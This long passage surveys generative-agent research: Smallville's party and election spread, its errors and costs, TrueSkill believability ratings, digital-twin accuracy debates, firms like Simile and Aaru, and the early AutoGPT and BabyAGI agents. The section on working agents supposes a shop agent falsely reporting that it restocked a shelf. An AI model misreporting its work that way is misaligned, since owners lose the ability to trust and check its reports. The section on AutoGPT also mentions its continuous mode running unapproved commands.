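For their main test, Park and colleagues ran all 25 characters for two game days without intervening and then interviewed each one. They had given two characters news that nobody else knew at the start. Isabella's memories included her intention to hold a Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe from 5 to 7 p.m. on 14 February, and Sam Moore's included his plan to run for mayor.

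By the end, 13 of the 25 knew about the party and 8 knew about Sam's candidacy, counting Isabella and Sam themselves. For every character who claimed to know, the researchers found the conversation in its memory stream where it had heard the news, so none of these answers was an invention. (Park and colleagues give 12 for the party in another version of the paper, which matches the number who knew apart from Isabella.)

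They also asked every character about every other and counted a relationship when both knew of each other, which is a weak tie. The density of this network, the share of possible pairs with a relationship, rose from 0.167 to 0.74. Of the 300 possible pairs among the 25 characters, about 50 had a relationship at the start and about 222 at the end, and the average character went from four acquaintances to nearly eighteen. Six of the 453 answers about other characters were false.

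Isabella invited twelve characters, spent the day before the party collecting materials and decorating, and got Maria to help. Five of the twelve came. Three of the others said they had conflicts, including Rajiv Patel, a painter busy with an upcoming show. The remaining four said in interviews that they were interested, but on the day of the party they did not plan to go.

The paper's introduction attributes all of this to a single suggestion from a user, and Park told Stanford HAI, "We didn't design anything at a societal level". Park's statement is more accurate than the introduction's. The researchers had drawn the map, written 25 biographies, decided who knew whom, and given Isabella the party's time and place. Maria asked Klaus to the party as her date, but the researchers had written into her description that she had a crush on him. No one scripted the invitations, the decorating or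 the guest list, which is still an impressive result for software that received only descriptions of individuals.

One run cannot show how much of the outcome was luck. *Infected Smallville* (2025), a study of how characters behave under the threat of disease, ran the party scenario three times without any threat. The party drew eight, six and eight guests, not counting Isabella, and word of it reached 13, 12 and 13 characters. The original result was therefore fairly typical, though its attendance was a little low. With a disease threat, only one or two characters came to the café in each run, and in two of the three runs no party took place. In one of those two, Sam came even though Isabella had postponed the party.

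Word of mouth is simple enough that much cheaper models can also imitate it. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) calls the 13 who heard and the 5 who came the field's most-cited numbers of their kind. It asked a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek whether characters would pass on the invitation and whether they would attend, fit a probability curve to each set of answers, and let the news spread through a network of 25 people. When each person had about six acquaintances, the news reached 11.4 people and 4.5 came. With four acquaintances it reached about 7, with ten about 19, and when everyone could talk to everyone it reached all 25. Smallville's actual network was not available for the comparison, so the close match at six acquaintances is partly a result of choosing that number. It is more informative that the news's reach depended heavily on who could meet whom, which in Smallville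 was partly determined by the biographies and the map.

### What went wrong

Some errors came from how the scaffold described the world. The shops closed at about 5 p.m., but a few characters walked in later because nothing told them that they couldn't enter a closed shop. Some entered an occupied dorm bathroom that had room for only one person, probably because real dorm bathrooms usually hold several. Park and colleagues suggested calling it a "one-person bathroom". As characters learned of more places, some began having lunch at the bar instead of the café.

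Characters sometimes failed to recall what they knew and sometimes added false details. Rajiv told an interviewer he had not been following the election closely, although he had heard about Sam's campaign. Tom Moreno was unsure whether there was a Valentine's party but remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella there. The search of his memories had found the planned discussion but missed the party itself. Characters rarely invented whole events, but they did embellish. Isabella correctly said that Sam was running, then added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Yuriko Yamamoto described her neighbour, an economist named Adam Smith, as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*. The model had filled a gap in her memory with information from its training.

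The characters were also too polite. Mei Lin greeted her husband formally and ended their chats by telling him it had been good talking to him, as always. Park and colleagues blamed instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests and behave helpfully. The effect built up as characters talked to each other. Other characters suggested a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event for Isabella's party, and she rarely refused, though neither idea suited her. When the researchers later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. Describing locations more clearly would not have fixed this, because the politeness came from the model and the memory stream stored its results.

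### The cost, and what the town was for

Simulating two game days cost thousands of dollars in model fees and took several days. *Lyfe Agents* (2023), which proposes cheaper characters, puts the cost at $2.50 or more per character per game hour, assuming a total of at least $2,000 and 16-hour days. For a game played in real time, the estimate is about $25 per character per hour, or $625 an hour for the whole town.

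Much of that money paid for repeated work. In *Affordable Generative Agents*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the original software retrieved 30 to 45 memories, about 2,000 tokens, as background for a conversation. They replaced these with a summary of about 100 tokens and a note on how the two characters felt about each other. They also saved the steps of routine activities, so that the model did not have to work out every morning how Klaus washes his face. The short summaries also removed an error in the original version, where Klaus sometimes mistook Isabella for a fellow student. They argue that characters in an unchanging town do only a limited number of things, and that once the software has saved these, it hardly needs the model for daily life.

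Cost mattered because games were one of the uses Park and colleagues had in mind. A shopkeeper who remembers a player's every visit would be better than one who repeats three lines, and Park said game companies had shown enormous interest since April. The paper also proposes that people could rehearse job interviews or painful conversations with a simulated partner, and that designers of an online forum could try out rules on simulated users before real people arrive. The team tested believability by having people rank the characters' interview answers, and believability is a reasonable standard for a game and perhaps for a rehearsal.

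Park was more interested in social science. He pointed to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, which showed that neighbourhoods can end up segregated even when residents have only a slight preference for neighbours of their own race. Schelling's people were dots on a grid, and Park hoped that richer characters could help such models capture more of human behaviour. The simulation has to be much more accurate for this use, because a forum designer needs to know what people would do, and a plausible story may be wrong about that. The paper recommends simulated people for early ideas and for theories that would be hard or risky to test on real ones, but says they should never replace real participants.

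*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason for caution. Ye and colleagues had language models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. They wrote the same player description as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table. Changing only the format moved the cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and by one point with another model. They did not test Smallville, but they expect loosely structured simulations like it to be the hardest to check. A designer who wanted to rely on such a town would have to run it many times with the biographies written in different ways, and in 2023 each run cost thousands of dollars.

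## Believability ratings and what replaced them

Park and colleagues wanted Smallville's characters to be believable, a word computer scientists had borrowed from animation. In 1981 the Disney animators Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston published *Disney Animation: The Illusion of Life*, which describes drawings "that appear to think and make decisions". Joseph Bates, whose Oz project at Carnegie Mellon University built characters for interactive stories, quoted the passage at the start of *The role of emotion in believable agents* (1994). *Believable Agents*, an online review of the field, quotes his definition of a believable agent as one that provides "the illusion of life, thus permitting the audience's suspension of disbelief".

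A character can be believable without being realistic, and Mateas (1999) gives Bugs Bunny as an example in *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents*. Such a character needs a personality, emotions, its own motives and relationships that change, but it does not need to be clever. It succeeds if the audience believes in it. Mateas, a member of the Oz group, contrasts this with ordinary AI research, where researchers count how many problems a program solved or how long a robot ran before it got into trouble.

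The Oz group also wanted an artist to control each character in detail. It distrusted systems whose behaviour emerges from simple parts, because nobody can author the result. Park and colleagues still relied on the audience to judge believability, but they gave up most of the artist's control because they were looking for behaviour that nobody had scripted.

### The BotPrize

Between Bates and Smallville, a contest called the BotPrize scored bots on how human they seemed to other players. From 2008, people and programs played the shooting game Unreal Tournament 2004 together, and every player had a gun for tagging an opponent as human or bot. According to Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen in *BotPrize 2012 Champion*, a bot had to be tagged as human more than 50% of the time to win the grand prize. No bot managed it until 2012, when two did. MirrorBot scored 52.2% and UT^2, from the University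 of Texas at Austin, scored 51.9%, while the next bot scored 36.0%.

The winning scores came from only 23 judgments of MirrorBot and 27 of UT^2, which works out to 12 and 14 "human" tags. One different judgment would have put either bot below half. UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing’s Centenary* (2012) reported that the judges found UT^2 more human-like than half the humans it played against, so they often mistook people for bots too.

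Both bots won partly by copying. *MirrorBot*, a paper by that bot's creator, credits the bot's habit of mirroring other players. UT^2 replayed recorded movements of human players when it explored or got stuck. Its programmers also made it aim worse while moving or at a distance, and had it pretend to take part in the tagging. These tricks removed the signs that gave bots away without requiring a theory of how people decide what to do.

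### Ranking the answers in Smallville

Smallville's characters could talk, so Park and colleagues interviewed them at the end of the two-day run. They wrote 25 questions, five for each of five abilities:

- Self-knowledge, such as asking a character to introduce itself.
- Memory, such as "Who is running for mayor?"
- Plans, such as what the character will be doing at 10 a.m. tomorrow.
- Reactions to invented situations, such as a burning breakfast.
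- Reflections, such as which recent acquaintance the character would like to spend time with, and why.

Four versions of the software answered each question. The full version could search all three kinds of entry in the memory stream: observations, plans and reflections. The second could search observations and plans, the third could search only observations, and the fourth had no access to the stream. As a human baseline, the researchers hired a different crowdworker (someone who does small paid tasks online) for each of the 25 characters. The worker watched a replay of the character's two days, read its memory stream and wrote answers in its voice.

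The judges were 100 American adults from Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies. Each spent about half an hour on the task and earned $15 an hour. A judge watched a replay of one randomly chosen character's life, with access to its memories, and then saw one question from each group along with all five answers. The judge ranked the answers to each question from most to least believable.

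The full version ranked first, and removing each kind of memory lowered the ranking. Without observations, the animator Abigail Chen denied knowing her acquaintance Rajiv Patel. Without reflections, Maria Lopez did not know what to buy Wolfgang Schulz for his birthday, although they had talked many times. With reflections, she suggested a gift connected to mathematical music composition.

### What a TrueSkill rating means

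Park and colleagues converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft built to match players of similar ability on its Xbox Live gaming service. It extends the Elo rating system used in chess to contests with more than two competitors.

TrueSkill represents each competitor's skill as a bell curve with a centre μ, the best estimate, and a width σ, the uncertainty about that estimate. By default, everyone starts at μ = 25 and σ = 8.33. The system models performance in any one contest as varying randomly around the competitor's skill, with a standard deviation β of 4.17 by default. After each contest, it raises the ratings of those who did better than expected, lowers the others, and usually narrows σ. Its designers, Graepel and Herbrich (2006), say that it uses only the finishing order, so a narrow win counts the same as a crushing one.

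The TrueSkill documentation includes a formula for the chance that competitor A beats competitor B:

P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) / √(2β² + σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²) )

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The full version of Smallville's software had a rating of 29.89, and the version without reflections had 26.88, a gap of 3.01. With the default β, the denominator is 5.98, so the chance that a judge would prefer the full version's answer is Φ(3.01/5.98), or about 69%. Against the version with no memory, the gap is 8.68 and the chance is about 93%. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for every opponent, assuming the default settings.

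| Source of the answers | Rating μ | Uncertainty σ | Chance that the full version ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 29.89 | 0.72 | – |
| No reflections | 26.88 | 0.69 | 69% |
| Observations only | 25.64 | 0.68 | 76% |
| Crowdworker | 22.95 | 0.69 | 88% |
| No memory | 21.21 | 0.70 | 93% |

### How much the ratings can bear

A rating of 29.89 only shows how one set of answers compared with the other four. The system starts each set at 25, and the five final ratings still average about 25.3. Five terrible sets of answers could have produced the same ratings as five excellent ones if the judges had ranked them in the same order with the same consistency.

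The human competition was weak. The software beat crowdworkers who had studied an unfamiliar character's simulated life for a single task. The first author read each worker's answer to one question to check that it was coherent and in character, and had four of the 25 sets redone. Park and colleagues say that this baseline tested only for basic competence and did not represent the best a person could do. A novelist or an improvising actor would have made a more interesting comparison. The difference between the crowdworkers and the software with no memory was not statistically significant. Either the memoryless software was surprisingly good or the workers were not trying very hard, and the second seems more likely.

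The comparison among the four versions of the software is more solid, but its outcome depended partly on the choice of questions. The test had a group of questions for each ability the researchers had built, so removing a part was likely to hurt performance. For example, software that cannot look up the past will do badly when asked who is running for mayor. The size of each loss is still informative, and reflections, the most novel part of the design, made a real difference.

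All four versions also worked from the same history. The researchers ran the town once with the full software, then restricted what each version could read before it answered, because separate runs would have diverged and made the answers hard to compare. They argue that this method probably understates the differences, since a character without plans would have lived a less coherent two days, perhaps eating lunch three times. That is plausible, but the study measured how well each version could talk about one town's past, not how a town run on the weaker versions would have turned out.

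Park and colleagues report that the full version beat the one with no memory by a misleadingly large effect size of d = 8.16, "or eight standard deviations". Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual observations. Men and women differ in height by a little under two standard deviations, so a difference of eight would be extraordinary. But σ in TrueSkill measures uncertainty about a rating, not how much the answers varied. With ten judges of the same opinions instead of 100, σ would have been larger and d much smaller, even though the characters had behaved identically. (The published ratings in fact give a d of about 12 by the usual formula.) It is better to compare the gap with β, the assumed variation from one contest to the next. The gap is about two β, which is still a large effect and is consistent with the estimate that a judge would prefer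 the memoryless answer about one time in fourteen.

### Plausible people and accurate ones

Relying on believability became a problem when researchers used similar tests to support claims about real societies, because each simulated answer can be plausible while the answers together give a wrong picture of the society.

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, describe a game that shows how believable simulated players can still mispredict human behavior. Two players each choose a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many points. A player who chooses exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra. Choosing 19 is believable, since it wins 39 points against an opponent who takes the guaranteed 20. Language models chose 19 or 20 almost every time, while people spread their choices widely, with a median of 17. A judge who saw one simulated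 player at a time would have found nothing odd, but predictions based on a thousand of them would have been badly wrong.

Judges are also poor at spotting machine text. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 simulations of interacting language-model characters, including Smallville. Subjective checks were the only main method of evaluation in 22 of them, and the only method of any kind in 15. Some had a language model do the judging. Yu and colleagues, who built the cheaper version of Smallville, used GPT-4 to decide whether a person or a machine had written the answers. When researchers did compare simulated text with real text, they found that the simulated people wrote longer, more polite and more articulate messages, even though readers struggled to tell the difference. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens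 for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) argues that as models improve, passing such tests is increasingly a sign of stylistic mimicry.

Larooij and Törnberg's best argument is that the way to check a simulation depends on its purpose. Researchers often simulate a social network to find out what a change in its algorithm would do, then check the simulation by comparing the style of its posts with that of real ones. Unless the algorithm responds to style, this check is irrelevant. The researchers need to know whether simulated users reply, share and quarrel under the same conditions as real users. For a town like Smallville, that would mean comparing each character with a particular living person.

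### A thousand interviews

Smallville's lead researcher, Joon Sung Park, took this step in 2024. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, he, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults, chosen to match the country on age, gender, race, region, education and party. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours about their life story and their views on current issues. It followed a script that sociologists had written for an earlier project and improvised follow-up questions.

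The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they repeated all of these tasks.

To simulate a participant, the software puts the interview transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a prompt and instructs the model to imitate that person. The simulation has no town or daily plan. The model answers the survey questions, and the researchers count how often its answers match the participant's.

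The study became known for the figure 85%, which many people have misread as the share of answers the simulated people got right. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) explain in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that it is a normalized score. People change some of their answers when asked again two weeks later, so Park and colleagues divided the simulation's accuracy by each person's own consistency. The simulated people were 85% as accurate at reproducing the real people's answers as the real people were themselves.

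The revised version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, reports the raw accuracies on 150 GSS questions. Dividing each by the participants' 79.5% consistency gives the normalized figures in the last column.

| Method of predicting a person's answers | Correct | As a share of 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| Everyone gives the sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
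| Simulation from demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The second row gives a baseline for the famous figure. Giving everybody the most popular answer scores 75% without using any information about individuals. The interview closes half the gap between that score and a person's own consistency, which is a substantial gain. Demographic facts alone, the method most earlier simulations used, provided almost none of it. Even a fifth of each transcript was enough for 67.1%.

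Richer information also improved predictions of personality, but not of choices in the economic games, in which people divided money or decided whether to trust a partner. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations from the interview and surveys missed participants' choices by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for simulations from demographic facts and 0.28 for predicting the average choice. The simulated players stayed too close to the choice that earns the most money.

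The simulations also distorted groups. Those built from demographic facts varied only 70% as much as real people, and those built from the interview and surveys varied 87% as much. In the five experiments, simulated participants typically reacted 8.2 times as strongly as real ones with demographic facts and 4.9 times as strongly with the full information. A scientist who used them to plan a real experiment would recruit too few people, because the effect would look easier to detect than it is.

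### The argument over digital twins

By 2025 researchers were calling such simulations of particular people "digital twins". In the most thorough outside test, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies with the same people, on topics from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and compared each person's answers with the twin's across 164 outcomes.

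The twins' average accuracy was 74.8%, on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. Twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 74.6%, a model with no personal information scored 73.4%, and random answers scored 62.9%. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was about 0.20, roughly the same as the correlation between height and intelligence. The average answer of a whole group of twins was about as close to the truth as the average answer of ten real people.

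Park and colleagues had reported a much higher correlation, and Peng and colleagues trace part of the gap to how each team measured it. Park and colleagues measured the correlation across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues measured it across people for each question, which is closer to what a social scientist usually wants to know. Suppose a survey asks people to rate the importance of honesty and their enjoyment of the dentist, both from 1 to 10. Nearly everyone gives a high number and then a low one. A twin that always gives typical answers will match every person's pattern across the two questions almost perfectly, but it cannot pick out the few people who like the dentist.

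They also objected that the interview data were not public and that some answers might already have been in the transcripts. In the revised study, Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview. They estimate that the interviews still contain the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. They also repeated Peng's test of whether twins are more like the people they simulate or a generic person. Simulations built from demographic facts agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. Simulations built from interviews and surveys agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time.

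Both results can be right, because twins do well when new questions are close to what people have already discussed, such as politics, religion and family. They do much worse on unfamiliar topics, which are the reason for wanting a twin. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on copying personalities, calls the interview study the strongest evidence available but describes it as a deliberately narrow test, since it compares only recorded answers.

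Changes of mind are even harder to simulate. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared how people and simulated versions of them changed their views. The simulations differed significantly from people unless they began with realistic opinions. Most simulated debates use characters with invented opinions, so they may go wrong from the first exchange.

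Hullman and colleagues object to the practice of checking a simulation on known cases and then trusting it on new ones. They cite a replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that people had not shown. A simulation that produces an effect nearly every time will score well if it is tested only on effects known to be real.

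Their alternative is to keep some human participants and use them to correct the simulation. In its simplest form,

estimate = average simulated answer + average of (real answer − simulated answer)

where the first average covers a large simulated group and the second covers a smaller group who answered in person and also have twins. Suppose 62% of 10,000 simulated people support a policy. Among 500 real people 50% support it, but 60% of their twins do. The twins run ten points too high, so the corrected estimate is 52%. If the real people are a proper random sample, the simulation's bias cancels out.

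But the saving depends on how well each twin predicts its person. With the best weighting of the simulated answers, the variance of the estimate falls by at most r², where r is the correlation between people and twins. At the 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found, that is 4%, which makes 500 participants worth about 521. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) examines whether such gains justify the cost of collecting the human data and running the models. A high fidelity score is not enough to show that they do, and at a correlation of 0.20 they rarely would.

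Anthis and colleagues defend the field while acknowledging five problems: too little diversity, bias, a tendency to please the user, humanlike answers produced by non-human processes, and failure in new situations. They consider all five tractable. They argue that most studies have used only a few of the available techniques, and that GPT-4 predicted most of the variation in average effects in a set of 70 American experiments. For now, they recommend simulations only for pilot studies, where missing an interesting possibility can be worse than a false alarm.

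The papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Hullman and colleagues also accept simulations for exploration. Ye and colleagues, whose prisoner's dilemma players behaved differently depending on how a description was formatted, propose modest checks for a simulation that only suggests a hypothesis, more for one that explains why something happens, and the most for one that guides policy. Under this rule, Smallville's party is a good source of hypotheses about how news spreads but a poor basis for explanations or policy.

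Newer work has begun to compare simulations with simpler methods. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) predicts how whole groups answer surveys, without interviewing anyone. On questions left out of training, about 4.5% of respondents would have to change their answer for the predicted and real distributions to match. The error was 5.6% when the national figure was used for every group, and 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics. These gains are small but can be checked, unlike the earlier believability scores.

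### Companies that sell simulated customers

Businesses are already using simulated people while the argument about them continues. Park founded a company called Simile, which builds simulated consumers for market research. Dina (2026) reports in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* that investors valued the company at $2 billion in July 2026, less than six months after it had raised $100 million. The pharmacy chain CVS used 400,000 of Simile's twins to study how to get patients to take their medicine. The consulting firm Deloitte and the finance app Wealthfront are also clients, and Simile hopes eventually to model all eight billion people on Earth. CVS, Simile's most prominent customer, has also invested in the company through its investment arm, according to CFi.CN's *AI公司Simile五个月估值达20亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

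Simile claims an accuracy of 85% to 99%. On the General Social Survey, predicting the most popular answer for everyone gives a normalized accuracy of 75%, so a buyer would need to know whether Simile's figures are normalized and how accurate a crude guess would be on the same questions.

Its rival Aaru, which simulates large groups from public and licensed data instead of long interviews, is worth nearly $1 billion, and its users include McDonald's and the accounting firm EY. Huxiu's *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026), a Chinese feature on the industry, reports that Aaru reproduced a complicated EY survey in a day, with results close to the original, but got the 2024 US presidential election wrong. EY had already run its survey when Aaru simulated it, whereas the election result was still unknown, like the outcomes customers pay Aaru to predict.

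### Agents with a job to do

Neither kind of score transfers easily to an agent that acts outside a simulation. Smallville's judges ranked interview answers, and for a character in a game a good answer is most of what matters. But a shop agent can give a plausible report that it has restocked a shelf when the shelf is empty. Judges comparing several agents' accounts of their day might well prefer a false account, especially if it was fluent and a more reliable agent wrote badly. They would have to check the stock to notice the problem, and that check would make the ranking unnecessary.

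Fidelity has a different defect, because a shop agent has no real person to match. Its owner does not want a copy of a particular shopkeeper's habits, and a faithful copy of a bad shopkeeper would score very well. Even with real people to match, the agents in the interview study did worst on the tasks closest to business, in which people made choices with real money.

The measures Mateas assigned to the rest of AI research suit a working agent, such as how many problems the program solved and how long it ran before it got into trouble. Profit is an obvious measure for a shop. All of these require a goal that someone can check, and the people who launched the first public agents in the spring of 2023 did not always provide one.

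## AutoGPT and BabyAGI: open-ended goals in public, spring 2023

A character in Smallville succeeded if its next action looked like something a person might do. In March 2023, a few weeks before the Smallville paper came out, hobbyists began giving language models goals such as earning money, starting a company or improving the world, where success meant getting the job done. The two best-known programs for this, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, appeared within days of each other at the end of that month. Both were free, and anyone able to install them could type in a goal.

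### HustleGPT, with a person as the tool

BabyAGI grew out of an experiment in which a person still took all the actions. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the next day the designer Jackson Greathouse Fall prompted it to act as "HustleGPT, an entrepreneurial AI" with $100 and the sole goal of making as much money from it as possible (Fortune, 2023). Fall would buy whatever GPT-4 told him to. According to The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT*, he ruled out anything illegal and any manual labour, and promised daily updates for 30 days.

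GPT-4 proposed a blog about sustainable living that would earn money from advertising and from affiliate links, which pay a site's owner when readers buy something through them. Fall built the blog and called it Green Gadget Guru, according to Futurism. On the second day he raised the target to $100,000, and GPT-4's plans grew to include hired writers and a software product.

By the fourth day Fall had attracted up to $7,700 in investments and donations, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT tried to run a business... it failed*. By 22 March the business had brought in $130 without any sales, ads or affiliate links, so that money did not come from GPT-4's plan. Fall stopped giving updates on the project in May, and the site's address later returned an error.

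Nearly all of these figures come from Fall. Outsiders could check that the website existed and later disappeared, and that his Twitter following rose from under 4,000 to more than 96,000. Backers put in about 59 times what the business earned, presumably because they liked the story.

Other people tried the same thing with even less money. Tiny Empires' *How I Built a Startup with a $1 Budget Using ChatGPT4* is a participant's account, published in a newsletter that was trying to attract readers. The largest sum came from a cryptocurrency called Turbo, which a 46-year-old man named Mankind started with a $20 GPT subscription. Fortune (2023) put its market value at $77 million that May, and Mankind had sold enough tokens to afford a house. Turbo's success is good evidence that traders would buy a joke coin with an AI story attached, though it is weak evidence of GPT-4's business judgement.

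### BabyAGI: a to-do list in a loop

Yohei Nakajima, an investor at the venture capital firm Untapped Capital, noticed that the people in these experiments only did what the model told them. On the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public*, he recalled wondering, "Could you just remove the person from that equation?" He gave himself a weekend to build a startup founder that would run on its own.

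He modelled the program on his own working day, in which he goes down a to-do list, adds tasks as he finishes others, and occasionally puts the list in a new order. BabyAGI does this with three prompts. The user supplies an objective and a first task, and the program then repeats these steps:

1. It takes the first task off the list and sends it to the model, together with the objective and the results of related earlier tasks. It saves the model's answer in a vector database.
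2. It sends the model the objective, the new result and the remaining tasks, and the model returns further tasks.
3. It has the model put the whole list in order of priority.

The published version of BabyAGI had 105 lines of code and could produce only text. When Nakajima gave it the objective of building a mobile health company, the model wrote about a business model, fundraising, hiring and competitors. The program could not search the web, so anything the model wrote about competitors came from its training. *BabyAGI*, a guide from LangChain, a company that makes software for linking prompts together, shows that without tools the program successfully lists tasks but gets no concrete results when it tries to carry them out. LangChain and other developers soon connected BabyAGI to tools.

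Nakajima's video of the program received about a million impressions on Twitter. He then gave the program the objective of making the world a better place, and after that, making as many paper clips as possible. The paper clip objective was a joke about a thought experiment in which a powerful AI with that single goal uses up everything humanity needs to survive. The model's first task for this objective was to create safety protocols, and Nakajima says that people worried about AI shared the post approvingly. But GPT-4's training text contained plenty of discussion of the thought experiment, and the program couldn't have made paper clips or created safety protocols.

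### AutoGPT, one step at a time

AutoGPT could take actions from the start. Kahn (2023) reports in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the small Edinburgh company Significant Gravitas, uploaded it to GitHub, a code-sharing site, on 30 March. The first version of its introductory page there, *Auto-GPT*, describes a program that "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth". A later version describes one that achieves "whatever goal you set".

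When the program starts, the user enters a name for the agent, a role and up to five goals. In one example, the name was VueGPT and the role was to create websites with the Vue toolkit. The program puts this information into every prompt, along with a list of constraints, a list of available commands and the format the model must reply in. *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, a technical guide from the investor Sequoia Capital, calls the result "a light prompting layer running on a recursive loop".

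The required reply has five parts. Xiao (2023), in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, a blog post for the company Jina AI, reproduces one from VueGPT, whose goal was to build a to-do-list website:

- **Thoughts:** check whether there is a newer version of Vue before starting.
- **Reasoning:** the newest version will have the latest features and bug fixes.
- **Plan:** look for updates, install any that exist, and otherwise begin the website.
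- **Criticism:** none.
- **Command:** search Google for the latest version of Vue.

The program executes only the command and adds its result to the next prompt. The user can read the other four parts, and the model receives them again on later steps.

Other commands read and write files, run code, generate images and save memories. Another starts a helper agent, a separate conversation with a GPT model that handles part of the job. Xiao found this feature promising but undeveloped because the helpers could not work at the same time or communicate with each other.

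For memory, AutoGPT stored earlier steps in a vector database and added the entries closest in meaning to the current situation to the prompt. Smallville's software also weighed how recent and important a memory was. Xiao thought the database was overkill. Even a long run rarely produced 10,000 entries, and an ordinary computer can compare a query with all of them in under a second, while each GPT-4 call took about ten seconds.

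By default, AutoGPT waited for the user after every reply. In the first version, the user typed "NEXT COMMAND" to let it continue. In later versions, the user could type "y" to approve one command, add a number to approve several in a row, write a comment for the model, or quit. In continuous mode, the program ran every command without waiting. The developers advised against using this mode, warning that the agent might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorise".

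BabyAGI kept an explicit task list from one task to the next, while AutoGPT had the model write a new plan at every step. AutoGPT also gave the model a command to declare its goals complete. In both programs, only the model that did the work evaluated it.

### What fifty steps cost

The programs were free, but every step required a paid call to OpenAI's model. GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of prompt and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of response, and its context window held about 8,000 tokens. Xiao assumed that each step filled the window, with 80% of it taken up by the prompt:

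- Prompt: 6,400 tokens × $0.03 / 1,000 = $0.192
- Response: 1,600 tokens × $0.06 / 1,000 = $0.096
- One step: $0.288
- Fifty steps, which he considered typical for a small task: $14.40

This is an upper limit, because early steps have little history to send and most replies are shorter than 1,600 tokens. With 4,000 prompt tokens and 300 response tokens, the same run costs $6.90. Analytics India Magazine quotes a user who said a trial "just wasted $10 of API access", which is between the two figures.

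Continuous mode could cost far more. At ten seconds a call, a program could make 2,880 calls in eight hours, which would cost about $830 at Xiao's price per step. A real bill would have been smaller because running the commands also takes time. Still, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn that accidental charges were the most immediate risk of these programs.

Xiao's more interesting complaint was that AutoGPT could not reuse a solution. If it spent $14.40 finding a Christmas recipe, it would spend about the same finding one for Thanksgiving, because it could not save the steps that worked and change one word.

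OpenAI's newer models cost less, but GPT-4 still costs $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4*. At the standard rates listed in OpenAI's *Flagship models* as of November 2026, Xiao's fifty full steps would cost $5.76 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $1.44 with the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol.

### What people tried

Kahn found users posting videos of BabyAGI looking for sales leads. Others used AutoGPT to research new products or prepare for podcasts, and several had versions write, test and debug software. People rarely post videos of failed runs, so these examples show what was possible when a run went well. Gizmodo judged in *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* that the general-purpose agents of the time could do little more than make lists, although some users said BabyAGI had simplified and tested code for them.

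Nakajima did find a regular use for his program, though this was far more limited than a startup founder that ran on its own. Before a call with a large company, he had it research the company's business units and suggest three uses of language models for each. For a company with seven units, he skimmed 21 ideas and used the best three to five. Writing the prompt took him ten seconds and reading the results about thirty, compared with 15 minutes for doing the research himself. It didn't matter much if the program missed a unit or suggested a bad idea, because he chose which ideas to use. He advised companies to start with work they wished they had time for and to leave critical work to people.

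AutoGPT's developers also cautioned that the program might not perform well in complex, real-world business situations, adding, "if it actually does, please share your results!"

### Why the runs went wrong

Xiao collected reports from users who had left AutoGPT running overnight and found it still repeating itself in the morning. He blamed the short list of commands and GPT-4's weakness at breaking a problem into pieces those commands could handle. The reply format probably made this worse, because every reply had to contain a command even when none would help, and a model that receives nearly the same prompt again is likely to return nearly the same command.

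Limited memory was another cause. The instructions, the history and any new web page had to fit in a context window of about 20 pages. If an earlier fact dropped out and the database search missed it, the agent might well look it up again.

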